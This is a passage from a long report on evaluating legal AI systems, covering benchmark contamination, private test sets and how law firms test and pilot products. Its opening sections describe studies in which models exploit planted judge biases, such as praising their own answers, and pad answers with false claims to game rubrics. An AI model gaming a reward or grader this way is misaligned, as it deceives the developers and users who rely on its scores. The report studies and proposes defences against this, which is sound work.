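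In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such biases to measure the damage. In one experiment, the model earned a bonus for praising its own answers. Ordinary training raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus lowered it to 36.1. Models exploited the planted bias in six of eight experiments. The first signs of exploitation appeared after 68 to 478 updates, so a short trial run may miss the problem.

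### What a perfect judge wouldn't fix

A model can also raise its score by meeting the criteria properly and neglecting everything else. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers from before and after medical training graded by the strong judge. Three leading models chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

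On a seven-point scale, the trained answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. The model could therefore earn marks by adding claims, and its answers became longer and contained more false claims.

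This evidence comes from medicine and science, and the judges were models, which have their own biases. Still, legal rubrics seem vulnerable to the same problem. Criteria such as those for the Crestview memo mostly reward stating a fact, a risk or a recommendation. Harvey's reward, as described, has no separate penalty for false statements that the rubric doesn't cover. But GLM-5.1 invented less after training, so the harm isn't inevitable.

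The main alternative to rubrics is training on lawyers' preferences. Yang and colleagues describe rubrics and preferences as the two dominant training signals for tasks where no program can check the answer. Their JudgmentBench experiment found that rubrics barely separated good answers from weaker ones. Preferences can reward judgment and clarity that a rubric omits. But lawyers in that experiment also favoured longer answers, so a model trained on their choices might learn to pad its memos too.

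### Keeping training honest

The simplest precaution is to check the model during training with a judge that doesn't supply the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this every 20 updates on medical questions. The score from the training judge kept rising, to 72%, but the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% after about 240 updates and then fell. A developer who watched only the training judge's score would have trained for too long and kept a worse model.

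They also found that leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each update is an easy way to reduce the problem. All attempts at a task are graded on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair, but a trick that exploits one criterion no longer raises the score every time. Late in training, this raised the largest model's score from the stronger judge by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. If a rubric tests the same point several times, as one PRBench rubric does, the developer should leave out the repeated criteria together. Otherwise, one copy will usually remain and keep rewarding the trick.

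Another approach, in *Judging the Judges*, uses several judges to set the reward and accounts for their disagreement. This should make it harder for the model to exploit one judge's weakness, though not a weakness the judges share.

Harvey's projects differ in how well they guard against models exploiting the grading. Tenet's reward favours shorter documents, and Kimi 2.6 graded its work during training. Vals AI follows Harvey's grading protocol and uses two judges from other companies. If Harvey used the same judges, Tenet's gains on LAB probably don't depend on quirks in how Kimi 2.6 grades. APEX-Agents uses a different judge, from Google.

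The GLM-5.1 results are less certain because GPT-5 Mini graded the final test and, it seems, the training attempts. Applied Compute found that GPT-5 Mini agreed with two stronger models on more than 97% of criteria, but counted only criteria on which the stronger models agreed with each other, presumably the clearer ones. It also ran this check on work by models that hadn't yet been trained on GPT-5 Mini's grades. A judge that is accurate on ordinary work can be much less accurate on work by a model trained on its grades.

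A developer can test for this by giving lawyers pairs of memos, one written by the model before training and one after, without showing them the rubric or telling them which is which. The lawyers choose the better memo and mark any false statements. The developer also records the length of each memo, since lawyers may prefer the longer one. If the trained model's rubric score has risen but lawyers don't prefer its memos, or the memos contain more false statements, the developer should go back to an earlier version of the model or fix the reward.

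## Preventing and detecting contamination

A developer who trains a model on legal tasks needs different tasks to test it on. Contamination occurs when a model is exposed to a test's tasks or answers, or to close copies of them, before it takes the test. This can happen during initial training, during later training or after release. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that researchers still lack a common definition of contamination. It is useful to distinguish four situations, because each affects a score differently.

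### Four ways a score can mislead

In the worst case, the training data contain the test item itself. If a model gets every memorised task right and solves the others at its usual rate, its score is:

observed score = m + (1 − m) × p

If a model has memorised a share m of a benchmark's tasks and its true completion rate on the rest is p, it would score m + (1 − m)p. A model that has memorised 10% of the tasks and can complete 20% of the rest would score 28%.

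Test items can get into training data without the developer realizing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle test. A correction then disclosed that the training data had also included the public test questions. The published scores were still informative because they came from a semi-private set that Anthropic hadn't trained on.

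In the second situation, the model's training data includes the source document, such as a public contract or judgment, but not the question. The model may therefore reproduce the contract's terms or the outcome of the case from memory. This usually raises its score less than training on the answer would. It can even lower the score if the builder has changed the document and the model answers from the original version.

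Third, a developer may train the model on other tasks by the same authors or from the same generator, as Harvey did with Tenet. The model learns what these authors tend to ask for, such as exact figures or severity ratings. The improvement on their test is real, but a partner with other priorities may benefit less from it.

In the fourth situation, a builder does no training but tries many versions of a system and keeps the one with the best test score. *Parthenon Law* reports that an optimised legal harness raised the criterion pass rates of three models by 7.4 to 13.8 points across the 1,251 public LAB tasks. Its rules stop an agent from reading the judge's output while it works, but they wouldn't stop a builder from tuning the harness to the same tasks between runs. Part of such a gain might therefore not carry over to new tasks. Luck also inflates the best score, but less so with this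 many tasks. If ten versions would each complete 20% of tasks in the long run, keeping the best adds about 1.7 points on 1,251 tasks, compared with 5.6 on 120.

### Why law is especially exposed

US federal court decisions can't be copyrighted and several websites publish them, so *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) assumes that models have almost certainly been trained on them. It used a model to summarise 500 cases and change the names of people and organisations before asking who should win. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found in early experiments that models had memorised European Court of Human Rights cases, especially famous ones. Even when a lawyer writes a completely new question, the model may therefore have already seen the case it is about.

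*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) gives an extreme example of contamination. A model had to predict a 2018 Social Security ruling using only information available about two weeks before it. With one method, all five claims behind the model's prediction described the ruling itself. But on average, legal predictions depended less on later information than the other kinds in the study, because most legal predictions relied on older precedents.

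Information that a model seems to recall can also be wrong. In a similar test in *TEMPO* (2026), a model gave six pieces of evidence about a disability claim, three of which postdated the cutoff. Two of those three were rulings against the claimant, who actually won.

Changes in the law cause a different problem, because an answer that was right when a lawyer wrote the key can become wrong. A model that has memorised the old key will score better than one that answers correctly under current law. Models can also make the opposite mistake and apply new law to old events, which often fall under the old law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested models on 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from around the time the Civil Code took effect. The models had learned the different versions of the statutes and the rules for choosing between them, but they still tended to apply the newer law.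 Giving them hints about the rules helped a lot.

Builders can at least tell the model to answer as of a particular date, as Vals AI does in Legal Research Bench when the law might change. This settles which answer is correct, but the model may still use later law. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test based on biomedical studies, cites evidence that models keep using later knowledge after being told not to.

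An agent with web access may also find the answer during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that reveal only the benchmark's name, pages that reveal some of the question's context, and pages that contain the answer. Vals AI turns off internet access for LAB, but it can't do that for legal research, because the task is to find the law. Instead it keeps 408 of Legal Research Bench's 413 questions private and bases them on invented facts. A tester can also search the agents' logs for the benchmark's name or passages from its questions, and discard the runs where either appears.

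Running a benchmark without search tools is a rough test of whether a model has memorised the answers. On Legal Research Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 fully answered 42.9% of the questions with tools and 8.7% without them, so it probably hadn't memorised many of the answers. The lower score may understate how much law the model knows, because a single invalid web address fails an answer, and addresses are hard to recall. Even without tools, the model earned 63% of the weighted points.

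### Private tasks and what they cost

The most common defence is to keep some tasks private, as Harvey does with 120 LAB tasks. Guha and colleagues note that publishing a test builds trust and lets outsiders find its errors, but the organiser then can't reuse it and has to pay for a new one. LAB's private set had 17 unsolvable criteria that no outside lawyer could have spotted by reading the rubrics. The private set is also less than a tenth the size of the public one, so its scores are much less precise.

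A tester can go further and tell the developer almost nothing. When Harvey wanted a score on the legal part of APEX, an older Mercor benchmark, it gave Mercor access to Tenet. Mercor tested it on 100 private tasks and didn't disclose the tasks, the runs or the individual task scores. Harvey therefore couldn't adjust Tenet to particular tasks, but it also couldn't find out why Tenet failed or challenge a bad criterion. The arrangement depends on trust in Mercor, which also helped create Tenet's training data and has to keep that data separate from the test tasks.

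Running a private benchmark can disclose its tasks to outside companies. A closed model usually runs on its provider's computers, so the provider receives the instruction and the client matter. If the judge is a closed model, its provider also receives the grading criteria. Vals AI has ranked 44 models with GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges, so it has presumably sent the private rubrics to outside services dozens of times. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the two judges, also have models in the ranking. There seems to be no evidence that either company has trained on this material. A tester can ask them to promise not to, but the promise is hard to verify. Using open models as judges on the tester's own computers would keep the rubrics in-house, though the providers of the closed models under test would still receive the documents.

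*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that restricted benchmarks may also enter training indirectly, through collections of data or through distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output. For example, a developer could train a model on a memo that another model wrote for a private task.

Keeping tasks secret also doesn't prevent familiarity with their format. Grupen and colleagues designed the private set to have the same practice areas and mix of tasks as the public one. Harvey encourages people to use the public tasks for training and for improving harnesses. This is a good use of them, but it can improve a model's results on the private tasks even if the model has never seen them. A test by different authors, such as Crosby's Redline Bench, gives a better idea of whether the improvement is general.

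### Recent cases, new tasks and careful splits

Builders can also use cases that courts decided after a model's training ended. *VERDICT* (2026) collected Chinese judgments from after January 1, 2025 to test systems based on DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5. Such a set goes out of date quickly. *BioStudyBench* lists published knowledge cutoffs for eight recent models, from September 2025 for Qwen3.8 27B to June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. A legal benchmark released in October 2026 that tested Opus 5.5 could have used only about three months of new decisions.

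The date of a judgment can also be misleading, because the facts may have appeared earlier in a lower court's decision, in the parties' filings or in the news. *BioStudyBench* excluded 95 candidate studies because earlier versions were already public. Excluding every case with an earlier published decision would remove many appeals. Synthetic documents avoid this problem but are less realistic.

Replacing tasks regularly limits the damage from any leak. Each question in Legal Research Bench took about four hours of attorney time. Replacing a quarter of the 208 questions in its test set each year would mean writing 52 new ones, which would take about 208 hours, or $104,000 at $500 an hour. The new questions might be easier or harder than the old ones, so the tester would need to run a few of the same models on both.

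A developer who divides tasks into training and test sets should keep related tasks in the same set. Several LAB tasks can come from one matter, and a random split might put the board resolutions for a purchase in training and the contract review for the same purchase in the test. The Stanford students who trained a small model on LAB grouped related tasks and assigned whole groups to each set, with 875 tasks for training, 188 for choosing between versions of the model and 188 for the final test. But the test then contains fewer unrelated groups, so its result depends more on which groups are assigned to it.

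The easiest defence is a marker string, a long random code that the builder puts in every file. Developers can remove files containing the code from their training data, but the defence depends on them doing so. If a model can reproduce the code, it was almost certainly trained on at least one of the files. However, people who copy a task often leave the code out, so a model that can't reproduce the code may still have memorised the task.

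### Comparing public and private scores

If a model does much better on public tasks than on private ones, contamination is an obvious suspect. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 completed 23.6% of 1,235 public LAB tasks, averaged over five runs, while Harvey found that it completed 11.7% of the private tasks. Treating each result as one pass over its tasks gives these standard errors:

public: √(0.236 × 0.764 ÷ 1,235) ≈ 1.2 points

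private: √(0.117 × 0.883 ÷ 120) ≈ 2.9 points

difference: √(1.2² + 2.9²) ≈ 3.2 points

The gap is 11.9 points, with a 95% range of roughly 6 to 18, so it's very unlikely to be chance. (Anthropic's own margin of 0.48 points is much smaller than 1.2, and presumably covers only the variation between its five runs.)

But Claude Opus 5 met a slightly smaller share of the criteria on the public tasks (93.7%) than on the private ones (94.1%). A model that had memorised many public answers should have met a larger share on the public tasks.

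Differences in testing could explain the gap. Anthropic ran the public tasks in its own version of the harness, with fewer tools, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Harvey grades with judges from more than one model family. With 60 criteria per task, a 23.6% all-pass rate would fall to about 13% if Harvey's judges wrongly failed one more criterion in 100 than Anthropic's did. The unsolvable criteria may also have lowered the private score, if Harvey tested the model before removing them. If those criteria made 17 tasks impossible, Claude Opus 5 completed about 13.6% of the rest.

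A fair comparison would use the same harness and judges for the public and private tasks, and would include models that can't have seen the public ones. GPT-6 Astra is a good candidate, unless later training added newer material, because Harvey published LAB on May 6, 2026, and *BioStudyBench* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as April 30. If GPT-6 Astra showed the same gap between public and private scores as newer models, the private tasks would just be harder. A larger gap for the newer models would be much better evidence of contamination.

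### Changing the facts or the names

A tester can also change a public question in a way that should change the answer. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, did this with SARA, a set of US tax problems. They first estimated how familiar each model was with SARA. They asked it to pick a problem's original wording from reworded copies, then adjusted for guessing and for any preference for certain answer positions. Next, they changed the numbers in the cases, the tax rules or both, and used a program to work out the new answers. The table shows accuracy on 100 yes-or-no problems that require calculation.

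| Model | Estimated contamination | Original | Cases changed | Rules changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5–92.0% | 99% | 86% | 84% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.1–73.0% | 96% | 83% | 83% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60.2–63.0% | 95% | 83% | 84% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8–37.0% | 80% | 82% | 81% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5–29.0% | 80% | 80% | 81% | 80% |

Scores fell most for the models that seemed to have had the most exposure to SARA, as contamination would cause. Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination substantially inflates reported scores.

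The effect may be smaller than it appears. Nine models scored 95% or more on the original problems, and all nine scored between 83% and 86% when only the cases or only the rules changed. Such similar scores could mean that the new answer key contains errors, since people checked only some of the new cases by hand. Where the cases changed, the false statements were also only 1% to 5% away from the correct tax, which may make them harder to reject. When the models had to calculate the tax themselves, GPT-5's score fell only from 80% to 74% when both the cases and the rules changed, and with about 100 problems that difference could be due to chance.

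Changing names had much less effect in another test. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, replaced the case names and citations in CaseHOLD's 5,314 test questions with invented ones. GPT-4o's F1 score fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of the answers stayed the same. So the model wasn't simply matching case names to rulings it had memorised. But the legal discussion and the answer options hardly changed, so the model could still have recognised the passages. Arvin accepts that the test isn't conclusive.

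*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) reports a much larger drop from rewording. GPT-4o reworded law questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, to describe the key people or things indirectly instead of naming them. The average accuracy of six older models fell from 63.5% to 43.7%. There were only about 17 law questions, so each model lost roughly three on average, and some of the reworded questions may simply have been harder to understand.

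### Completing missing text and comparing dates

Another test hides part of an item and asks the model to fill it in. Reddy M and Karmakar hid either a wrong answer option or a word in 513 MMLU questions. They counted a question as memorised if a model reproduced at least half of the hidden option's words or the exact missing word. By this standard, the models had memorised 72.5% of the questions on average. That figure is probably far too high, since anyone with legal training can complete "beyond a reasonable ___" without having seen the question.

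This is a serious weakness in law, where much of the wording is standard. *Generative Gap Filling* found that models can usually work out a clause that has been hidden from a recent public contract. A better test is to ask for details that nobody could guess. If a model without access to the files gives $458 million as the price the buyer is paying in LAB's fictional Crestview deal, it has seen the task or something written about it.

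Testers can also compare a model's accuracy on material from before and after its training cutoff. *ORQA* (2026) did this with questions about professional knowledge, and 14 of 15 models did at least as well on the newer material. This is very weak evidence about the most recent models, because GPT-5.4, for example, had only three newer questions. *Test of Time* (2025) also found no consistent drop after the cutoff in mathematics and physics, and accuracy sometimes rose slightly.

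In law, scores could also drop on newer cases because the cases themselves change over time. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) trained models on 428,000 Ukrainian court decisions from three periods and found that predictions got worse when the models were tested on a different period. To separate this effect from contamination, a tester can include an older model whose training ended before both groups of cases. If that model also does worse on the newer cases, they are probably harder, and the newer model's drop in score is little evidence of memorisation.

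## Deciding what to deploy

A law firm's closed matters make good test material because developers are unlikely to have trained on them. But preparing and marking each task takes lawyers' time, so a firm should first list the work it might delegate and use published results to narrow the choice of products. It should then set its pass marks, test two or three complete products on its own matters, and pilot the best one with lawyers reviewing all its output. The same order works for a company's legal department and for a vendor deciding whether a new feature is ready for customers.

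### What to delegate, and what a mistake would cost

The list should name specific pieces of work, because a tool can be good at one job and bad at another in the same practice. For each piece, the firm estimates how long it takes by hand, what a missed mistake would cost, and who might catch the mistake in time. Here are some invented entries:

| Work | Time by hand | Result of a missed mistake | Who might catch it |
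|---|---|---|---|
| First review of a confidentiality agreement | 1 hour | An awkward clause in a minor contract | The lawyer who negotiates it |
| Chronology for a trial team | 8 hours | A missing email, perhaps an important one | The team, which uses the chronology for months |
| Finding cases to cite in a brief | 4 hours | Court sanctions and a weaker case | The opponent or the judge |
| Change-of-control memo for a purchase | 6 hours | The buyer loses a major contract | Possibly nobody before closing |

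Mistakes in finding cases and in writing a memo on contracts could do similar harm, but the case search is much easier to check. A lawyer can open and read every cited case, while the only sure way to find a clause missing from the memo is to read the contracts again. So finding cases may be the better job to delegate.

Legora sorts its test cases by how long they would take a senior associate. Short ones take up to about half a day, medium ones one to three days, and long ones a week or more. Models scored about the same on short cases and differed more on long ones, so the choice of model matters less for a firm that mostly wants help with short jobs.

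A legal department may not have time records. *The Model is Not the Answer*, a vendor-written article in Today's General Counsel, suggests reviewing the past year's spending on outside law firms to see what work the department sends out.

### Making a shortlist

According to LawNext, Harvey hopes firms will use LAB to find out which work they can hand to an agent and then review, and which still needs lawyers throughout. With only five private tasks per practice area, the results are too imprecise for that, but they can help eliminate weak candidates.

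The most useful ranking comes from the benchmark whose tasks are closest to the planned work. An immigration practice could start with Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, which has 262 expert-written questions. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 75.4%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 72.1% and Muse Wonder Full with 71.2%. A test of this size can't reliably separate them, so all three belong on the shortlist. A firm that relied on Vals AI's LAB ranking instead might have dropped the Claude models, since even the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scores far below Muse Wonder Full there.

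Buyers should also check that a ranking is still being updated. Vals AI's *CaseLaw v2*, a test on Canadian court cases, ranks Grok 4.3 first with 79.3%, but Vals AI has archived the ranking, so the newest models are missing.

A shortlist can include different models for different jobs. In Harvey's May 2026 test, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, cost about $50.90 and took 22 minutes per task. GPT-5.5 cost about a third as much, and Gemini 3.5 Flash finished in under six minutes. Grupen and colleagues recommend matching the model to the task. Their evidence that different models lead in different areas of law comes from very few completed tasks, but the differences in cost and speed are large. A firm could reasonably use a fast, cheap model to sort documents and an expensive one to write the memo.

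### What a launch announcement can show

OpenAI's launch of Astra for Law in September 2026 is a good example of the evidence vendors give buyers. The product combines GPT-6 Astra with instructions for legal analysis and a search index of American case law, statutes, regulations, court rules and administrative decisions.

OpenAI tested Astra for Law on 200 private questions from Vals AI's Legal Research Bench. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* that it passed the overall correctness check on 54% of them, compared with 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search, when both ran at their highest effort setting. On questions about case law, Astra for Law found 24% more of the reference cases.

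The 15.3-point gap is about three times its standard error of 4.9 points, so the index and instructions almost certainly help, but the product still failed 46% of the questions. The comparison is with OpenAI's own model, so a firm can't tell whether Astra for Law is better than the research service it already pays for. The 200 questions come from the benchmark's validation set, so if OpenAI used them to choose between versions of the product, the score is probably a little too high.

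Legal Research Bench gives credit for finding the right authority, which suits a product built around a search index. Its scores are weak evidence of how well a product drafts. At launch, only selected firms had access, so most buyers couldn't run their own comparison.

OpenAI's engineers also helped individual firms build their own tools. Sullivan & Cromwell's tool compares a new agreement with the firm's negotiating playbooks and selected precedents, then proposes changes. No public benchmark can show how well the tool works, because the right changes depend on what the firm is willing to accept.

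### Testing the product on closed matters

Even firms without custom tools have their own standards. Brainyacts' *The AI Test Law Firms Aren't Running but Should Be* points out that partners might still heavily rewrite a memo that passed a public test before a client sees it.

A bare model's score can be a poor guide, so the firm should test the complete product, with the settings, templates and document system its lawyers would use. Legora tests models inside its customer product for the same reason.

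A firm should test the tool on a random sample of its recent closed files, in roughly the proportions of its real work. The sample should also have the firm's usual mix of simple and difficult questions, as Thomson Reuters (2025) advises.

The firm then has to restore each file to its state on the day a lawyer received the assignment, removing the finished memo and any later emails that discuss its conclusions so the tool can't copy the answer. If the tool can search the firm's document system, the memo must be inaccessible there too. The firm also has to check that its clients' terms allow the test and that the vendor won't keep the documents or train on them.

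The memo the firm originally sent is useful for comparison, but it shouldn't be the answer key, since it may contain mistakes. Lawyers who didn't work on the matter can mark the firm's memo and the AI's without knowing which is which.

Two firms have published their own tests. For Linklaters' *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)*, senior lawyers marked answers to 50 hard questions of the kind a specialist two years after qualification could answer. Each answer could earn up to five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, averaging 6.4 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for the best model in October 2023.

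An average score of 6.4 could mean that most answers were mediocre, or that some were excellent and others dangerous. Repeating questions makes the difference easier to see. In 2025, Allens asked seven models 30 questions three times each, which gave its 23 experts 630 answers to mark. Allens calls a model's work on a question high quality only if the three answers average at least 8 out of 10. The best models, GPT-4o and o1, reached this level on only six questions. Allens says the amount of review a model needs depends on both the average quality of its answers and how much they vary.

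Linklaters advised against using the models for English law advice without expert supervision, but thought they could be useful for first drafts and cross-checks. Law Gazette reports that the firm found them better at summarising well-known areas of law than at applying the law to facts or interpreting clauses. All the models in both tests are now obsolete, so a firm today should use the same method to test current models instead of relying on the published scores.

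### How many tasks to use

Suppose that one product completes 60% of a certain kind of task and another completes 70%. A firm wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and at most a 5% chance of seeing one when the products are equally good. If each product does a separate sample of tasks, each sample needs this many:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 353

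Here p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. At half an hour per answer and $500 an hour, marking both samples would cost about $176,500.

The firm can save a lot by giving both products the same tasks. Only the tasks on which one product succeeds and the other fails then help to separate them. If d is the share of such tasks, the number needed is:

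n = 7.84 × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If the better product succeeds where the weaker one fails on 15% of the tasks, and the reverse happens on 5%, their results differ on 20% of the tasks (d = 0.20). The firm then needs about 149 tasks, and marking costs about $74,500. The saving depends on the products tending to fail on the same tasks. If their successes were unrelated, d would be 0.46 and the firm would again need 353 tasks.

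Most firms can't spend even $74,500 on one comparison, and they may not need to. About 50 shared tasks are enough to detect a 20-point gap if d is 0.30. If a small test shows no clear winner, the firm can choose by price, security, or how easily lawyers can check the work.

### Setting pass marks first

The firm should write down its pass marks before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a partner who likes one product can decide that 62% is good enough, or that the measure on which it came first matters most. Solicitors Journal's *How law firms can truly know if AI works* advises each firm to set its own thresholds according to the risk of the task, the firm's regulatory duties and its quality standards.

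It makes sense to set separate pass marks for usefulness and serious mistakes. For reviews of confidentiality agreements, a firm might require that at least 80% need no more than ten minutes of correction and that no more than 5% contain a serious mistake.

The limit on serious mistakes is much harder to test. A product that makes a serious mistake in 5% of its reviews would still have about a 5% chance of completing 60 tasks without one (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 60 tasks without a serious mistake are just enough to support a limit of 5%. A limit of 1% would take about 300. Where even a 1% chance of a serious mistake is too high, few firms can run a test large enough to justify leaving out the lawyer's check.

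Vendors need minimum scores too. Alexander says Thomson Reuters does not consider a capability ready until it improves against its attorneys' standard. Improvement alone is a weak condition, because a rise from 40% to 50% would satisfy it.

### When delegation pays

Suppose an associate who costs $500 an hour takes six hours to write a change-of-control memo. There is a 1% chance that the finished memo contains a serious mistake, which would cost $20,000 on average. The expected cost of writing the memo by hand is:

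6 × $500 + 0.01 × $20,000 = $3,200

An AI system can draft the same memo for $50, roughly what Claude Opus 4.7 cost per task in Harvey's test. The associate reviews each draft for 2.5 hours, and 70% of the drafts then need 1.5 hours of repair. Of the drafts, 20% contain a serious mistake, and the associate misses 15% of these mistakes, so 3% of the finished memos still contain one:

| Cost with AI | Calculation | Amount |
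|---|---|---|
| AI system | | $50 |
| Review | 2.5 × $500 | $1,250 |
| Repair | 0.70 × 1.5 × $500 | $525 |
| Missed mistakes | 0.20 × 0.15 × $20,000 | $600 |
| Total | | $2,425 |

With these invented numbers, the AI saves $775 per memo. The next table shows how much each input would have to rise, with the others unchanged, before writing the memo without AI became cheaper.

| Input | Assumed | By hand is cheaper above |
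|---|---|---|
| AI cost per memo | $50 | $825 |
| Review time | 2.5 hours | About 4 hours |
| Repair time per flawed draft | 1.5 hours | About 3.7 hours |
| Share of drafts that need repair | 70% | Never |
| Share of serious mistakes the reviewer misses | 15% | 34% |
| Cost of a missed mistake | $20,000 | About $59,000 |

The cost of running a model hardly matters. Legora calls it "a rounding error" compared with the value of the work, and some models now cost only cents per task.

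The cost of a mistake matters a great deal. If missing a clause could cost the buyer a $1 million contract, the expected cost is $31,825 with AI and $13,000 by hand. But these figures assume that a lawyer with AI misses more than a lawyer alone. If only 0.5% of the AI-assisted memos contained a serious mistake, against 1% of the others, using AI would be cheaper however much a mistake cost, and it would save more as that cost rose. So for important work, the firm most needs to know which method lets fewer mistakes through. LAB rankings can't show this, because LAB tests the AI without a lawyer.

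### Why the all-pass rate and the criterion pass rate can both mislead

In this example, 70% of the AI's drafts need repair, so its all-pass rate is at most 30%, close to the 27.1% of the leading model in Vals AI's LAB ranking. The firm still saves money. It would save $550 per memo even if every draft needed repair, as long as the repairs took no longer and serious mistakes became no more common. Repairing a draft that lacks three points out of 60 is faster than starting from a blank page, provided the lawyer can find the missing points without doing all the work again.

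Without review, the same AI would cost $50 plus 20% of $20,000, or $4,050 per memo, which is more than writing it by hand. A high criterion pass rate doesn't solve this problem. A memo that meets 96% of the criteria may omit two severity ratings or the most important contract, and may include invented facts that no criterion covers. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, for example, met nearly all the criteria but often added false statements.

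To decide on unreviewed use, the firm needs to know how many of the documents contain a serious mistake. In the example, skipping the review and repairs saves $1,775 but lets through the 85% of serious mistakes that the reviewer would have caught. This pays only if the share of drafts with a serious mistake is below:

$1,775 ÷ (0.85 × $20,000) ≈ 10%

If a mistake costs $1 million, the limit falls to about 0.2%. To show that a product meets that limit, a firm would need to run it on more than 1,400 test tasks without a serious mistake. Unreviewed use is therefore most plausible for cheap, frequent jobs with little at stake, such as sorting incoming documents by type.

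### Explaining the law and finding local help

A product can be good enough for one function but not for another, even within the same conversation. Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models on 252 scenarios in which a person, played by GPT-5, asks for help with a civil legal problem in one of six US states. The models could ask questions and search the web. EconoTimes reports that they met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining legal concepts, but only 30% to 50% for naming a particular service, such as a local legal aid office.

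Most of the models offered a national directory instead, which leaves the user to work out which of the listed organisations serves their area. Steenhuis (2025) writes in *That's So FETCH* that people who aren't directed to the right help may miss a deadline, or lose their home or custody of their children while they wait.

Vals AI considers a model a dependable first contact if it meets at least 80% of all the criteria. No model did. Qwen 3.8 Max came closest, with 76.4%. Although the overall score would rule out every model, an organisation that considered each function separately could still use one for part of the job. The model could explain what an eviction notice means and ask for the person's county and type of problem. Ordinary software could then look up the right office in a list that staff keep up to date, so the model would never have to recall or search for it.

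The explanations would still need safeguards, because the models missed 13% to 22% of the criteria. A missing detail about court procedure may do little harm, but someone who isn't told the deadline for responding to a lawsuit could lose the case. Lawyers could write fixed text for the most important deadlines in each state and have the software add it.

The organisation should also consider what would happen to these people without the tool. A 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, found that low-income Americans got no help or not enough for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Legal aid organisations turned away 49% of requests. A decent explanation may be much better than nothing for someone who has been turned away, but a wrong referral could waste the little time they have. The benchmark can't show whether the benefits outweigh the harms,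 because it measured the models' answers and not whether real people got help.

### Running a pilot

A test on closed matters shows how good the drafts are, and a pilot shows how lawyers work with them, including how long they take to review a draft and how many mistakes they miss. In the pilot, lawyers use the product on live matters for a month or two, review every draft in full and record how long each review takes. A second lawyer reviews a random sample of the drafts without seeing the first lawyer's corrections.

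The firm can also plant serious mistakes in drafts for closed matters and see whether reviewers find them. Planting them in live matters would be reckless. If reviewers miss three of 20, the best estimate of their miss rate is 15%, as in the example above. But the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 38%, and the AI stops saving money at 34%. With 15 missed out of 100, the range narrows to about 9% to 24%. Reviewers shouldn't know which drafts contain planted mistakes, or they will read those drafts more carefully than usual.

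### Testing again after every change

Vendors often replace the model in a product, and an average score can hide how the change affects a particular task. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that when Legora tried GPT-6 Astra, performance rose by nearly 40% on one accounting task but by only about 3% on average across Legora's benchmark. The task was to check every figure in a set of draft accounts against 41 documents.

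Legora also confirmed that the new model passed every check the previous one had passed, and about 50 more. This is worth checking because a model can improve on average and still get worse at some tasks. Zuva, which makes contract analysis software, gives the example of a release that gets better at finding assignment clauses and worse at finding change-of-control clauses. A firm that does mostly acquisitions would be worse off with that release.

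The new model found all four errors that Legora had planted in the accounts, including a £500,000 gap. That is encouraging, but a model that finds only half of such errors would find all four about once in 16 attempts.

A product can change even if the model stays the same. Legora ran the same models in its product twice, two months apart, and quality rose by about 5% on average. Legora attributes the gain to improvements it made to the software around the models. This is plausible, but Legora also uses the benchmark's failed criteria to decide what to improve, so part of the gain may not carry over to tasks outside the benchmark.

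A firm needs a fixed set of tasks to compare versions. Thomson Reuters keeps one within CoCoBench, and Allens asked the same questions in 2025 as in 2024. But fixed questions can leak into training data. Allens published its 2024 report online and warns that models may have learned from it, although it found no answers copied word for word. A firm can keep its tasks private and add a few from newly closed matters each year.

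*The Model is Not the Answer* argues that a team that re-evaluates its tools whenever a new model comes out never builds AI into its work. This is a fair criticism of switching vendors every few months, though the vendor that wrote it benefits when customers stay. Checking a product the firm already uses, however, takes much less work than choosing a new one. The firm could run the same 30 tasks after each change to the product, have an LLM judge mark them, and ask a lawyer to look only at the criteria whose result changed. If the product now fails important criteria, the firm can keep the old version, if the vendor allows it, or go back to full review until it has run a larger test.

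### Monitoring use

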